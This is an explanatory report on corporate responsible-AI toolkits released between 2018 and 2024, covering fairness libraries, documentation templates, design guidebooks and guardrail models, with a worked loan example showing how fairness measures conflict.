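# Corporate responsible-AI toolkits, 2018 to 2024: what firms published, what critics said, and whether developers changed what they did

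## What a responsible-AI toolkit is and what it would mean for one to work

A responsible-AI toolkit is a packaged set of software, questions, templates or instructions meant to help people who build artificial intelligence find and deal with its harms. Its intended users are practitioners, meaning anyone whose job is to build or ship AI systems, such as engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Technology companies published many of the best-known kits between 2018 and 2024, and universities and non-profit groups added others. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 938 entries in July 2025. It is harder to measure how far any of these tools has changed the way people build AI.

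### Where harm gets into a model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by hand. For example, a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan gathers records of past borrowers' income, debts, years in the job, and whether they repaid. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes about as closely as they can. The trained model gives each new applicant a score, and the bank lends to those who score above some cut-off.

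People make choices at every stage, and several of them can unintentionally hurt applicants. The records cover only people the bank has lent to, so if its loan officers used to turn away good borrowers from one neighbourhood, the bank has little data about that neighbourhood to train the model on. An analyst who deletes race from the data may leave in the postcode, which often carries much of the same information. Someone also has to decide what counts as failing to repay and how to measure the model's success. If the measure is overall accuracy, a model can score well and still be wrong far more often about a small group than about everyone else. Whoever sets the cut-off also decides how many good borrowers the bank will refuse to avoid lending to a bad one.

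Lending has become a common example in this field, partly because public credit data exist. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found loan and credit scenarios in several of the tool tests it reviewed.

### Five kinds of toolkit

The kits differ in which of these choices they touch, and in what they ask of the person using them.

- A fairness library is software that computes how a model's results differ between groups of people and offers methods to reduce the difference. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is one. The bank's analyst could use it to compare how often the model wrongly refuses men and women.
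- A checklist is a set of questions for a team to go through during a project. Deon, a small program that data scientists run from the command line, generates one.
- A documentation template is a standard document with headings to fill in. Google's Model Cards describe a trained model, its intended uses and its limits; datasheets do the same for a dataset. A card for the loan model might warn that its makers trained it on car loans and never tried it on mortgages.
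- A guidebook is a published collection of design advice and exercises for product teams, such as *Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise* from the software company integrate.ai.
- A guardrail model is a model or rule set that screens what goes into or comes out of a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text or images. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is an example. The loan model has no use for it, though the bank's customer chatbot might.

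Scholars have no widely agreed definition of "toolkit", and the term overlaps with labels such as "toolbox" and "field guide", according to *From Concept to Community* (Wilner, Adavi and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of people who design toolkits for teachers, librarians and activists. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023), a close reading of 27 AI ethics toolkits, uses the word for any curated collection of tools and materials, including some whose makers never called them toolkits. The OECD sorts its catalogue into technical, procedural and educational tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from a team based largely at Microsoft Research, reserves "tool" for software and classes guidelines and documentation as "processes". A bank whose staff fill in model cards but never open a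 fairness library has therefore adopted a tool by the OECD's definition and a process by the Microsoft team's. Adoption figures from different studies may not be comparable for this reason.

A toolkit is also different from a statement of principles. According to Papademas and colleagues, organisations have issued more than 80 sets of AI ethics principles since 2016. Most of them agree that AI should be fair, transparent and safe, but an analyst who accepts these principles still doesn't know which error rates to compare or what to do if they differ. A bare formula for fairness is at the other extreme and takes considerable expertise to apply. Berman and colleagues place responsible-AI tools between the two. They excluded 17 candidates from their sample for being too general and 35 for being mathematical building blocks that no practitioner could use directly.

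Unlike a voluntary toolkit, a law can be enforced against those who ignore it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, and a lender that breaks it can be taken to court. Toolkit makers do borrow from law, however. Audit-AI, a tool that looks for discriminatory patterns in a model's predictions, takes its standards from US guidelines on employee selection, and Wong and colleagues point out that its documentation doesn't address whether those standards suit any other setting. A bank that ran Audit-AI on its loan model would be applying hiring standards to lending.

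### The toolkit as a genre

Some scholars think a toolkit's format matters as much as its contents. Wong and colleagues treat the toolkit as a genre of communication, a recognisable form with expectations about how people will act on it. For example, most people who receive a page of empty boxes start filling them in, whatever the page is about.

The idea comes partly from the media scholar Shannon Mattern, whose 2021 essay *Unboxing the Toolkit* was about toolkits in general. According to Wong and colleagues, she says that anyone who designs a kit also imagines its user, makes an implicit argument about which forms of knowledge matter, and proposes how the world should be. Wilner and colleagues report that she also describes toolkits as "boundary objects", which are specific enough to meet a local user's needs and general enough to be used in different places.

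The tension between those two demands is clearest in a kit unrelated to AI. Christopher Kelty's *The Participatory Development Toolkit* (2017), published in the journal Limn, examined a cloth-covered briefcase that development professionals Lyra Srinivasan and Deepa Narayan put together in 1994. It held 221 activity cards, 65 pictures, 11 charts and a guidebook, which development workers were supposed to use to get villagers to diagnose their own problems. Participatory development started from the idea that each village is different. But a toolkit, Kelty wrote, is "a device for decontextualizing" because its contents have to be standard enough to work anywhere. The contents also don't work by themselves, so the kit needs a skilled user.

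The briefcase's makers knew this, and their guide repeatedly warned users to adapt the activities and be ready to hand over control. Critics of the wider movement were still dissatisfied. Kelty cites Frances Cleaver, who complained that "toolboxes" of techniques had turned participation into a managerial exercise and removed its politics. Kelty adds that it isn't clear how often anyone used the briefcase, and that by 2001 it wasn't clear that participatory development relieved poverty any better than non-participatory development.

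Applied to the bank, the argument is roughly that a fairness library is built for someone who writes code and has both the model and data on applicants' sex or race. It relies on statistical knowledge and offers fixes that adjust the data, the model or the cut-off. A loan officer who suspects that the loan itself is a bad deal for poor borrowers can't use the library to investigate. Wong and colleagues worry that practitioners may come to doubt whether problems the toolkit doesn't cover are ethical problems.

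This seems right about what the format encourages, but not every toolkit presumes that its user is an engineer. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from a group that included the University of Washington and the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, gives members of the public questions to ask about surveillance technologies that governments use. People also don't always behave as a designer presumed. The analyst might run the library, see a worrying number, and take it to a colleague who redesigns the loan. Reading the toolkit can't show whether that happens.

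### Usability and effectiveness

Berman and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a tool can work, usability and effectiveness. Usability is how easily a particular group of people can use the tool. Effectiveness is the extent to which using it causes the change it was made for, in a given setting. The bank's analyst might find a fairness library quick and pleasant to use, and produce a chart that shows women doing worse. If the bank still launches the same model on the same day, the library is usable but ineffective at this bank.

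A third term, efficacy, refers to whether a tool produces the desired result under ideal experimental conditions, as distinct from effectiveness, which is whether it helps in an ordinary workplace with deadlines and sceptical managers.

Usability and effectiveness can conflict. Many of these tools exist because their makers think the normal way of building AI is inadequate, yet the makers often promise that the tools will fit into it with little or no extra code. Berman and colleagues cite a study that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The automated tool saved users time, but the researchers cautioned that people who explore less may also understand less.

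No one can test whether a tool works until someone has said what it is for. Berman and colleagues recommend writing out a theory of change, a chain of if-then statements that leads from the tool to its goal. Their example is a template for documenting datasets: if the people who make a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and practitioners read that record before choosing the dataset, then teams will train models only on suitable data. For the bank, the chain, which can break at any condition, might be that if the analyst runs the library, the result reaches the person who sets the cut-off, and that person has the authority and some reason to act on it, then the bank will refuse fewer creditworthy women.

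### Five levels of effect

Cutting such a chain at the points where someone could look for evidence gives five levels at which to judge a tool.

| Level of effect | At the bank | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Analysts have heard of the fairness library | Answers from a broad sample of analysts, enthusiasts and others |
| Used | Analysts run it on the loan model | Code, logs or reports showing that it ran on this model |
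| Changes a decision | The team picks another model or cut-off, or delays the launch, because of the result | A comparison with what this team or a similar one chooses without the library |
| Changes the product | The model that scores real applicants wrongly refuses fewer people in the group that did worse | Error rates of the live model before and after, and grounds for ruling out other causes |
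| Changes what happens to people | Creditworthy applicants whom the old model would have refused get loans and repay them | Lending and repayment records by group, with a comparison |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness that responsible AI exists and matters from the skills to act on it, and they found many studies in which awareness had grown but skills had not. Wilner and colleagues call the use of a toolkit ambiguous and dependent on context. It could mean that an analyst downloaded the library, ran it once out of curiosity, or runs it before every release. A tool that stops at the first level may still serve as advertising for the firm that published it, which is part of what critics mean by ethics washing.

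The gap between the last two levels is easy to overlook. Loan officers may override the new scores. Or the bank may lower its cut-off for one group and lend to people who then can't repay, which leaves them with debt and a damaged credit record. That would still be an effect at the top level, because an effect's level depends on where it occurs and not on whether it is good.

Guardrail models fit the scheme a little awkwardly. Once a team installs one, it screens every exchange without anyone making a new decision. The third level therefore covers only the choice to install it, and the main question is whether it blocks the right things.

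### Which studies can reach which level

Reading a toolkit provides no evidence about any of the five levels, because it shows only what the maker expected. A survey can provide evidence about the first level, and about the second if we trust people's reports of their own habits. Public code repositories are better evidence of use because they record what people did, but they are unlikely to include, for example, a bank's loan model.

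Evidence for the third level comes from interviews and experiments. In an interview, the bank's analyst can explain how a result moved up the hierarchy and where it stopped, but she can't say with much confidence what would have happened if nobody had run the library. An experiment supplies that comparison. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the tool and others to work without it, then look at which model each group chooses. Laboratory results of this kind are evidence of efficacy, but the setting is artificial. In one test that Berman and colleagues describe, participants played the decision-maker for an imaginary team and read a colleague's analysis in a notebook, so no one had to persuade a boss of anything.

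The fourth and fifth levels require data from inside the firm, or from a regulator or auditor who can get them. Before-and-after figures help but don't isolate the library's effect, because the bank may have retrained its model on new data in the same month that it adopted the library. The cleanest design would give the tool to some teams at random and withhold it from others. Where that is impossible, researchers in health policy and education use substitutes such as difference-in-differences, which compares the change among those who received something with the change over the same period among those who didn't. Berman and colleagues see obstacles to using such methods in AI development, because both the tool and the working practices around it keep changing. They don't think these obstacles are decisive, since education researchers face similar disruptions when pupils switch classes halfway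 through a trial or teachers go on strike.

Very little research has this form. Deng and colleagues collected 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible-AI practice in industry, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. The review covers only studies that involved people from industry, so experiments on students alone are excluded, but the great majority of the studies it includes relied on asking people what they do. Part of the difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. As of 2024, Berman and colleagues found no clearly defined measures of a better development process or outcome, and no agreement on what a control group would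 be.

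## What companies published between 2018 and 2024

Between May and September 2018, Facebook, Accenture, Google and IBM announced tools for finding bias in AI models. The research behind the tools was older, and some of the methods in IBM's tool date from 2012. By 2018, though, technology companies faced public criticism over several issues, including biased models.

### The pressures of 2018

The clearest evidence of bias came in February, when *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Existing test collections could easily hide such a gap because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. The method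 was easy to copy, and most of the fairness libraries that followed also split test results by group and compare error rates in some form.

In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that collected information on the people who installed it and on their friends. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, later found that the consultancy had obtained the data by deception, to profile and target voters. By April Facebook put the number of affected users at as many as 87 million, up from roughly 50 million in the first reports (Segarra, 2018, *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*). *He got Facebook hooked on AI* (Hao, 2021) describes Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI at Facebook, apologising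 to an audience days after the story broke. A fairness test wouldn't have prevented this, because such tests examine a model's predictions and the fault lay in who could take data out of Facebook.

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

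Six days later Google published its AI principles, which listed seven objectives, the second of which was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Engineers could build tools to help meet the objectives, but not the ban on weapons, because testing a model can't show whether the company ought to sell it to an army. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025, and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google went ahead with the deal even though close to 600 employees signed a letter against it.

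It is hard to say how far these events caused the tools that followed. IBM's launch post doesn't mention *Gender Shades*, although one of the toolkit's three tutorials covers classifying faces by gender, the task the audit had just found IBM's product failing at. Accenture had appointed a lead for its responsible AI work in January 2017, more than a year before any of the three episodes. Pymetrics, a recruiting start-up, already needed a way to test its own hiring models. The scandals probably gave companies a reason to publicise and release work that some of their researchers had wanted to do anyway.

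### The main releases

| Date | Toolkit and maker | Intended users | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Fairness Flow, Facebook | Facebook's own engineers | Internal and optional |
| By June 2018 | audit-AI, pymetrics | Data scientists | Free |
| June 2018 | Fairness tool, Accenture | Client companies, including staff who don't code | Part of a consulting business |
| September 2018 | What-If Tool, Google | Anyone examining a model | Free |
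| September 2018 | AI Fairness 360, IBM | Researchers and data scientists | Free, with a separate cloud service |
| By October 2018 | Deon, DrivenData | Data scientists | Free |
| May 2019 | People + AI Guidebook, Google | Designers and product managers | Free |
| May 2019 | Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, Microsoft | Designers | Free |
| 2019 | AI Ethics Cards, IDEO | Designers | Free |
| April 2020 | Fairness checklist, Microsoft | Product teams | Free |
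| May 2020 | Fairlearn white paper and dashboard, Microsoft | Data scientists | Free |
| August 2020 | LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit | Engineers with very large datasets | Free |
| December 2020 | SageMaker Clarify, Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | Feature of a paid platform |
| December 2021 | Responsible AI Toolbox, Microsoft | Data scientists, later also managers | Free, then also in a paid platform |
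| April 2023 | NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA | Developers of chatbots | Free |
| July 2023 | Responsible Use Guide, Meta | Developers building on Llama 2 | Free advice beside a binding licence |
| December 2023 | Llama Guard, Meta | Developers building on language models | Free under Meta's licence |
| February 2024 | Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, Google | Developers building on language models, Gemma above all | Free advice and tools beside binding terms |

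### 2018: measuring bias

Academics published a fairness toolkit before companies did. *Aequitas* (2018) describes a library that a University of Chicago team released in May 2018 as a Python package, a command-line program and a web application, so that both policymakers and data scientists could use it.

The start-up pymetrics, much smaller than IBM or Google, was the first company to give away a tool of this sort. It built audit-AI to make sure that its own models didn't rely too heavily on traits associated with one demographic group, then published the code. Its product lead, Priyanka Jain, told VentureBeat that makers of technology had a responsibility to share such tools. The tool also had a legal side, because the US hiring guidelines built into it covered the assessments that pymetrics sold to employers. Its documentation suggests running the same tests on models that predict credit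 scores or whether a prisoner will reoffend.

Facebook did not release its tool, Fairness Flow, to the public. It announced the tool on 2 May 2018 and had first tried it on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers, Quartz reported. Facebook's account of that week's developer conference, *AI at F8 2018* (2018), mostly lists things the company was giving away, including software for building AI models and a program that plays the board game Go. It describes Fairness Flow in one sentence, as an internal way to search for bias in systems already in use. Nearly three years later, Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) described the tool as a Python library for comparing a model's performance across groups, and said that using it was "currently optional". Facebook wanted to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually but didn't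 yet have the tools and processes for its full range of products.

Accenture, a consulting firm, intended to make money from its tool. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the firm's responsible-AI work, developed it with a study group of researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. She launched it at a London conference in June 2018. In New's interview *5 Q’s for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, she said her mandate was to build solutions "and create a business out of it". She said a talk on 21 definitions of fairness inspired the tool, and that she chose a definition with a basis in US discrimination law because companies could act on it. Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* names Allied Irish Banks as the pilot client.

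Chowdhury told Axios in *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* (2018) that nobody could "push a button and fix for fairness", and that the tool worked best on models that sort cases into categories. She also said that trading accuracy against fairness was too big a decision to leave to an engineer, so guidance had to come from company leaders. The tool was meant partly to start that conversation.

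Google released the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018. It lets people explore a model's results on screen, for example by changing one fact about a person and seeing how the prediction changes. Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, gave convenience as the main reason for building it. Analysts were writing new code for every such question, which wasted time and excluded people who couldn't program. Wexler describes two successes from trials inside Google. One team discovered that a bug was making its model ignore a column of data, and another found patterns in the examples its model handled badly. The post presents fairness as one of the tool's main uses, but neither success, as Wexler describes them, is about fairness between groups of people.

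IBM followed eight days later with the largest of the 2018 libraries. AI Fairness 360 had 30 measures of fairness and nine methods for reducing bias, and IBM's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes it as a summer project by teams in India and the United States. The post credits ten research papers for the toolkit's contents, only one by IBM's own team. IBM's contribution was therefore mostly engineering, putting other people's methods behind a common interface that data scientists would recognise. The accompanying paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), lists two main aims, to help move fairness algorithms from research into industry and to give researchers a common framework for comparing their methods.

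IBM's press release, reproduced in TweakTown's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, said that other open-source resources had "focused solely on checking for bias in training data". This was wrong, since Aequitas and audit-AI both examine models' predictions. IBM's own launch post lists both among eight earlier projects the company admired, and makes the more defensible claim that AI Fairness 360 was different because it focused on reducing bias and on being usable in industry.

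IBM also had commercial reasons. According to TOP500, a site that covers high-performance computing, the company hoped that wider use of AI would bring in customers, though it wasn't trying to earn money directly from the library. At the same time, IBM announced a cloud service for businesses, with a dashboard that explains a model's decisions and highlights possible bias. Tech Monitor quotes IBM as saying that the service's records would help with regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

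Deon is an ethics checklist and, unlike the other toolkits of 2018, doesn't measure anything. DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions with social aims, had released it by October, when its makers discussed it in *Of Checklists, Ethics, and Data with Emily Miller and Peter Bull* (2018), an episode of The Python Podcast.__init__. The current checklist has 21 questions, from whether people consented to the use of their data to whether the team can switch the model off. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* says the list aims to keep teams from overlooking important work when deadlines press, and describes the intended users as "good-faith actors". Teams may delete any question they think irrelevant. The company says "Of Oaths and Checklists", an article by Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil, heavily inspired the list.

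### 2019 and 2020: designers, managers and documents

Nearly all the 2018 tools were designed for people who had already decided to build a model and wanted to inspect it. Over the next two years, companies began to write for people making earlier decisions, such as what the product should do and how it should behave when it is wrong.

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, which had also worked on the What-If Tool, published the *People + AI Guidebook* on 8 May 2019 for product managers and user-experience professionals. The guidebook drew on more than a hundred people from Google's product teams, outside experts and academic research. Its six chapters, each with a worksheet, cover topics such as users' needs, what users think the system is doing, how much they should trust it, and what happens when it fails. Google called the guidebook "a toolkit of methods and best practices" in PAIR's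 *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader*. A later edition added design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit.

Microsoft published its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* in the same month. Its researchers condensed more than 150 existing recommendations into 18 and had 49 design practitioners test them against 20 popular products. One guideline tells designers to mitigate social biases. Most are about ordinary good design for systems that make mistakes, such as making clear what the system can do and letting people easily correct it. Both documents address harms that a fairness library misses, since people may trust a system too much or have no way to recover from its errors. But a company that cared only about selling more products would still want its designers to follow most of this advice.

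In 2019 the design consultancy IDEO published its AI Ethics Cards, a deck of four principles and ten activities for design teams. One of the principles is not to presume that AI is desirable. This was still unusual in 2025, when RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI*, a white paper from a British research programme, observed that toolkits usually cover how to use AI and rarely whether to use it at all.

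Researchers at universities and corporate laboratories introduced standard documents to the field. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated in March 2018, proposed a document modelled on the sheets that come with every electronic component and describe its characteristics and test results. The aim was to make dataset creators reflect on what they were doing and to give users enough information to avoid misusing the data. The team included people from Cornell, Georgia Tech, Maryland and the AI Now Institute, and three of its members did much of the work while at Microsoft. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in late 2018, and a team at IBM proposed a similar document called a FactSheet.

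Companies adopted these ideas, though not always as their creators intended. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and said that nobody should automate the process, because people could then produce a datasheet without reflection. In July 2020 Google released a Model Card Toolkit that fills in parts of a model card automatically from records of how a team trained the model. A model card is a different document from a datasheet, and software is arguably better than people at copying facts such as a model's error rates. Still, the more of a card the software writes, the less the team has to think about. Facebook said in a 2021 post that Instagram's integrity systems already used model cards, each containing a bias assessment from Fairness Flow, and that it planned to cover every Instagram model by the end of 2022.

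Microsoft's 2020 fairness checklist grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier ones. Its researchers argued that companies had written those checklists without consulting the people who would have to use them, and that practitioners might misuse them. They drafted the new one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The lead researcher, Michael Madaio, later worked with Wong and colleagues on *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a critique of the toolkits as a whole. Some of the field's sharpest critics have worked inside the companies that make the toolkits, which makes it harder to treat the toolkits simply as public relations.

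Companies kept releasing fairness libraries, but had started to explain them differently. Google (2019) presented Fairness Indicators, a set of tools for computing fairness measures regularly, as part of its commitment to the principle on unfair bias that it had published the year before. Microsoft's Fairlearn began in 2018 as code to accompany a research paper. In a May 2020 white paper on the library, Microsoft warned that fairness is partly a social problem and that no software can fully remove bias from a system. LinkedIn gave a more practical reason for releasing its own toolkit that August. It said existing libraries couldn't handle datasets as large as its own, so its engineers had written one that spreads the calculation over many computers.

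Wong and colleagues searched research papers and Google in May and June 2021 and found 57 candidate toolkits.

### 2020 to 2022: features of a paid platform

Anyone who uses a free library has to find it, install it, connect it to their company's data and keep it running after the model goes live. Companies that rent out computing for machine learning could do much of this for their customers, and from 2020 they began building responsible-AI checks into their platforms.

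Amazon announced SageMaker Clarify in December 2020 as part of SageMaker, its cloud service for building and running models. Clarify compares groups in the training data and in the model's predictions, and can alert customers if the figures shift once the model is in use. It also estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Amazon said developers needed greater visibility into their data and models to limit bias and explain predictions. Amazon charged customers for the computing their checks used.

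Microsoft moved from free software to a platform more gradually. Its Responsible AI Toolbox, released in December 2021 as free code, put Fairlearn in one dashboard with tools that explain a model's predictions and find the kinds of cases on which it fails most often. Practitioners had been switching between separate programs for these jobs, and Microsoft wanted to combine them. In 2022 the company added the dashboard to Azure, its cloud service, along with a printable scorecard that data scientists could give to managers or auditors.

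These products now addressed a slightly wider range of harms, covering predictions that nobody could explain as well as unequal results. IBM had also expanded its free software this way, releasing a companion toolkit for explaining models on 8 August 2019, as Computerworld noted. The intended user had changed more than the harms, because a compliance officer who has to show a regulator that the bank tests its loan model has little use for a Python library but may well want a dated report. Regulation was becoming a stronger selling point, particularly after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

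This phase has the least clear boundaries of the four. IBM and Accenture had been selling fairness checks to businesses since 2018, and free tools didn't disappear. For example, IBM moved AI Fairness 360 to LF AI, a branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in July 2020, the same year that Amazon launched Clarify. But the commercial side kept growing. RAi UK cites a British government count from November 2024 of 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK, 84 of them British companies specialising in it.

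Customers who paid for a platform didn't have to use its fairness features. A bank could train a loan model on SageMaker without ever using Clarify. When companies did set conditions, they did so through rules about access. In June 2022, for instance, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its face-recognition service and describe how they planned to use it. The same month, it published its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its own product teams.

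### 2023 and 2024: guardrails for generative AI

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed what companies worried about most. An analyst can count a loan model's mistakes for each group once the bank knows which borrowers repaid, but a chatbot can be asked anything and can answer in any words. A single reply might do harm by giving instructions for making a weapon, inventing a fact or encouraging someone's thoughts of suicide. A fairness library can't evaluate these replies until someone has decided which ones count as errors.

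NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023 for developers who build applications on language models. Developers use it to write rules that keep a chatbot on topic, block unsafe replies and limit which outside programs it can connect to. NVIDIA said businesses needed these applications to be accurate, appropriate, on topic and secure. Some of these requirements protect the public, while others protect the business, for example by keeping its customer-service bot from discussing politics. NVIDIA made the code available for free and also included it in software it sold to companies.

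In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Whoever ran a copy was responsible for any filtering of what users sent and received, which a company can do itself when it keeps a model on its own servers. Meta therefore had a particular reason to give developers safety tools. Its Responsible Use Guide, published the same day as Llama 2, told developers how to choose a suitable use, adapt the model safely, and screen its inputs and outputs. In December Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that does this screening. It reads a user's message or a chatbot's reply and judges whether it falls into one of six unsafe categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. Developers can change the categories to suit their product.

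Google did much the same in February 2024, when it released its downloadable Gemma models with a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit. The toolkit contained guidance on setting safety policies, a method for building a safety filter from a few examples, and the Learning Interpretability Tool, for investigating a model's behaviour. Some of that tool's creators had also worked on the What-If Tool. In July 2024 Google added ShieldGemma, a set of ready-made filter models comparable to Llama Guard.

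Universities and non-profits had a smaller part in designing these tools than in designing the fairness libraries, whose methods came mostly from published research. Developers build a guardrail model from a capable language model, and by 2023 companies had most of those. Universities and non-profits did supply some of the tests. Meta tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations labelled by researchers at the University of California, San Diego.

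The terms of use also changed. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 accepted a licence that prohibited a list of uses, and Gemma came with a similar list. Developers who broke these conditions could lose the right to use the model. The toolkits remained optional, so a developer could ignore the Responsible Use Guide and install no filter, as long as the finished product was legal and avoided the prohibited uses.

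Bias remained a concern after the tools changed. Google's 2019 post on Fairness Indicators described, as an example of unfair bias, a moderation system that keeps flagging harmless comments from certain groups as toxic and so shuts those people out of the conversation. A guardrail model is also a moderation system, so a developer who installs one would need something like a 2018 fairness library to find out whether it blocks some people's harmless messages more often than others'.

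Whoever controls a filter can also easily loosen it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon requires the company to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful.

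## How the main kinds of tool work and how well they measure

Suppose a bank uses a fairness library to check its loan model on two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan. The model approves 50 of them, along with 10 people who wouldn't repay. In group B, 40 people would repay, and the model approves 30 of them, along with 6 who wouldn't.

### Measuring one loan model

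A library can turn these counts into several figures, of which four matter most here.

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model approves. It is 60/100, or 0.60, in group A and 36/100, or 0.36, in group B.
- The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves. It is 50/60, or 0.83, in group A and 30/40, or 0.75, in group B.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who wouldn't repay whom the model approves anyway. It is 10/40, or 0.25, in group A and 6/60, or 0.10, in group B.
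- Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. It is 50/60 in group A and 30/36 in group B, or 0.83 in both.

These figures support opposite conclusions about whether the model is fair. The four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring, treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is only 60% of group A's, so the model fails. But a loan officer could argue that the model doesn't hold anyone in group B to a stricter standard, because approved applicants repay equally often in both groups. Creditworthy people in group B could object that the model refuses a quarter of them but only a sixth of creditworthy people in group A. Yet the model is more accurate overall for group B, where it is right about 84 people, than for group A, where it is right about 80.

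The measures also need different data. Anyone with a list of decisions can compute selection rates. Precision requires repayment records, but only for people who got loans. The true and false positive rates depend on what refused applicants would have done, which a real lender never observes. Analysts usually test the model on past borrowers instead, which leaves out everyone the lender refused.

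Now suppose the bank approves 12 more people in group B, of whom 5 repay.

| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| True positive rate | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The ratio of selection rates reaches 0.80. Five creditworthy people get loans that the old model would have refused them, but seven others now have debts they can't repay, and group B's precision falls to 0.73. A library can compute every number in the table, but the bank has to decide how many defaults it would accept in exchange for five good loans.

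### Why the measures conflict

The four-fifths rule conflicts with equal precision here because the two groups repay at different rates. If the bank wants to approve 48 people in group B with a precision of 0.83, 40 of them must repay, and only 40 people in group B would. The model would have to find all 40 while approving only eight who wouldn't, which is possible in principle but much better than it does for group A. The bank could instead bring the ratio to 0.80 by cutting approvals in group A from 60 to 45, but this wouldn't help anyone in group B.

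A theorem from 2017 establishes a stricter conflict, between precision and the two error rates. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who was studying predictions of reoffending, worked from an equation that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) restates. If p is the share of a group that would repay, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

In the equation, the true positive rate and p give the number of good loans, and precision then gives the number of bad loans that come with them. Dividing the bad loans by the number of people who wouldn't repay gives the false positive rate. This is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.25, for group A and 0.67 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.10, for group B.

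Suppose the bank requires a precision of 0.83 and a true positive rate of 0.83 in both groups. Only the first term on the right then differs between the groups, so the false positive rate has to be 0.25 in group A and 0.11 in group B. No algorithm can avoid this difference unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model makes no mistakes.

Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for models that give each person a score. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't repay. A model can meet all three conditions only under the same two exceptions.

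Base rates differ in the data researchers use. In Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, 31% of men and 11% of women have an income labelled as high.

The theorem rules out exact equality, but a bank might settle for something close, so it is less clear how much the theorem matters in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible measures. The lending example shows how this can happen. After the extra approvals, the groups' true positive rates differ by only 0.04 and their false positive rates by 0.03. Precision differs by 0.10, which some lenders might accept and others wouldn't.

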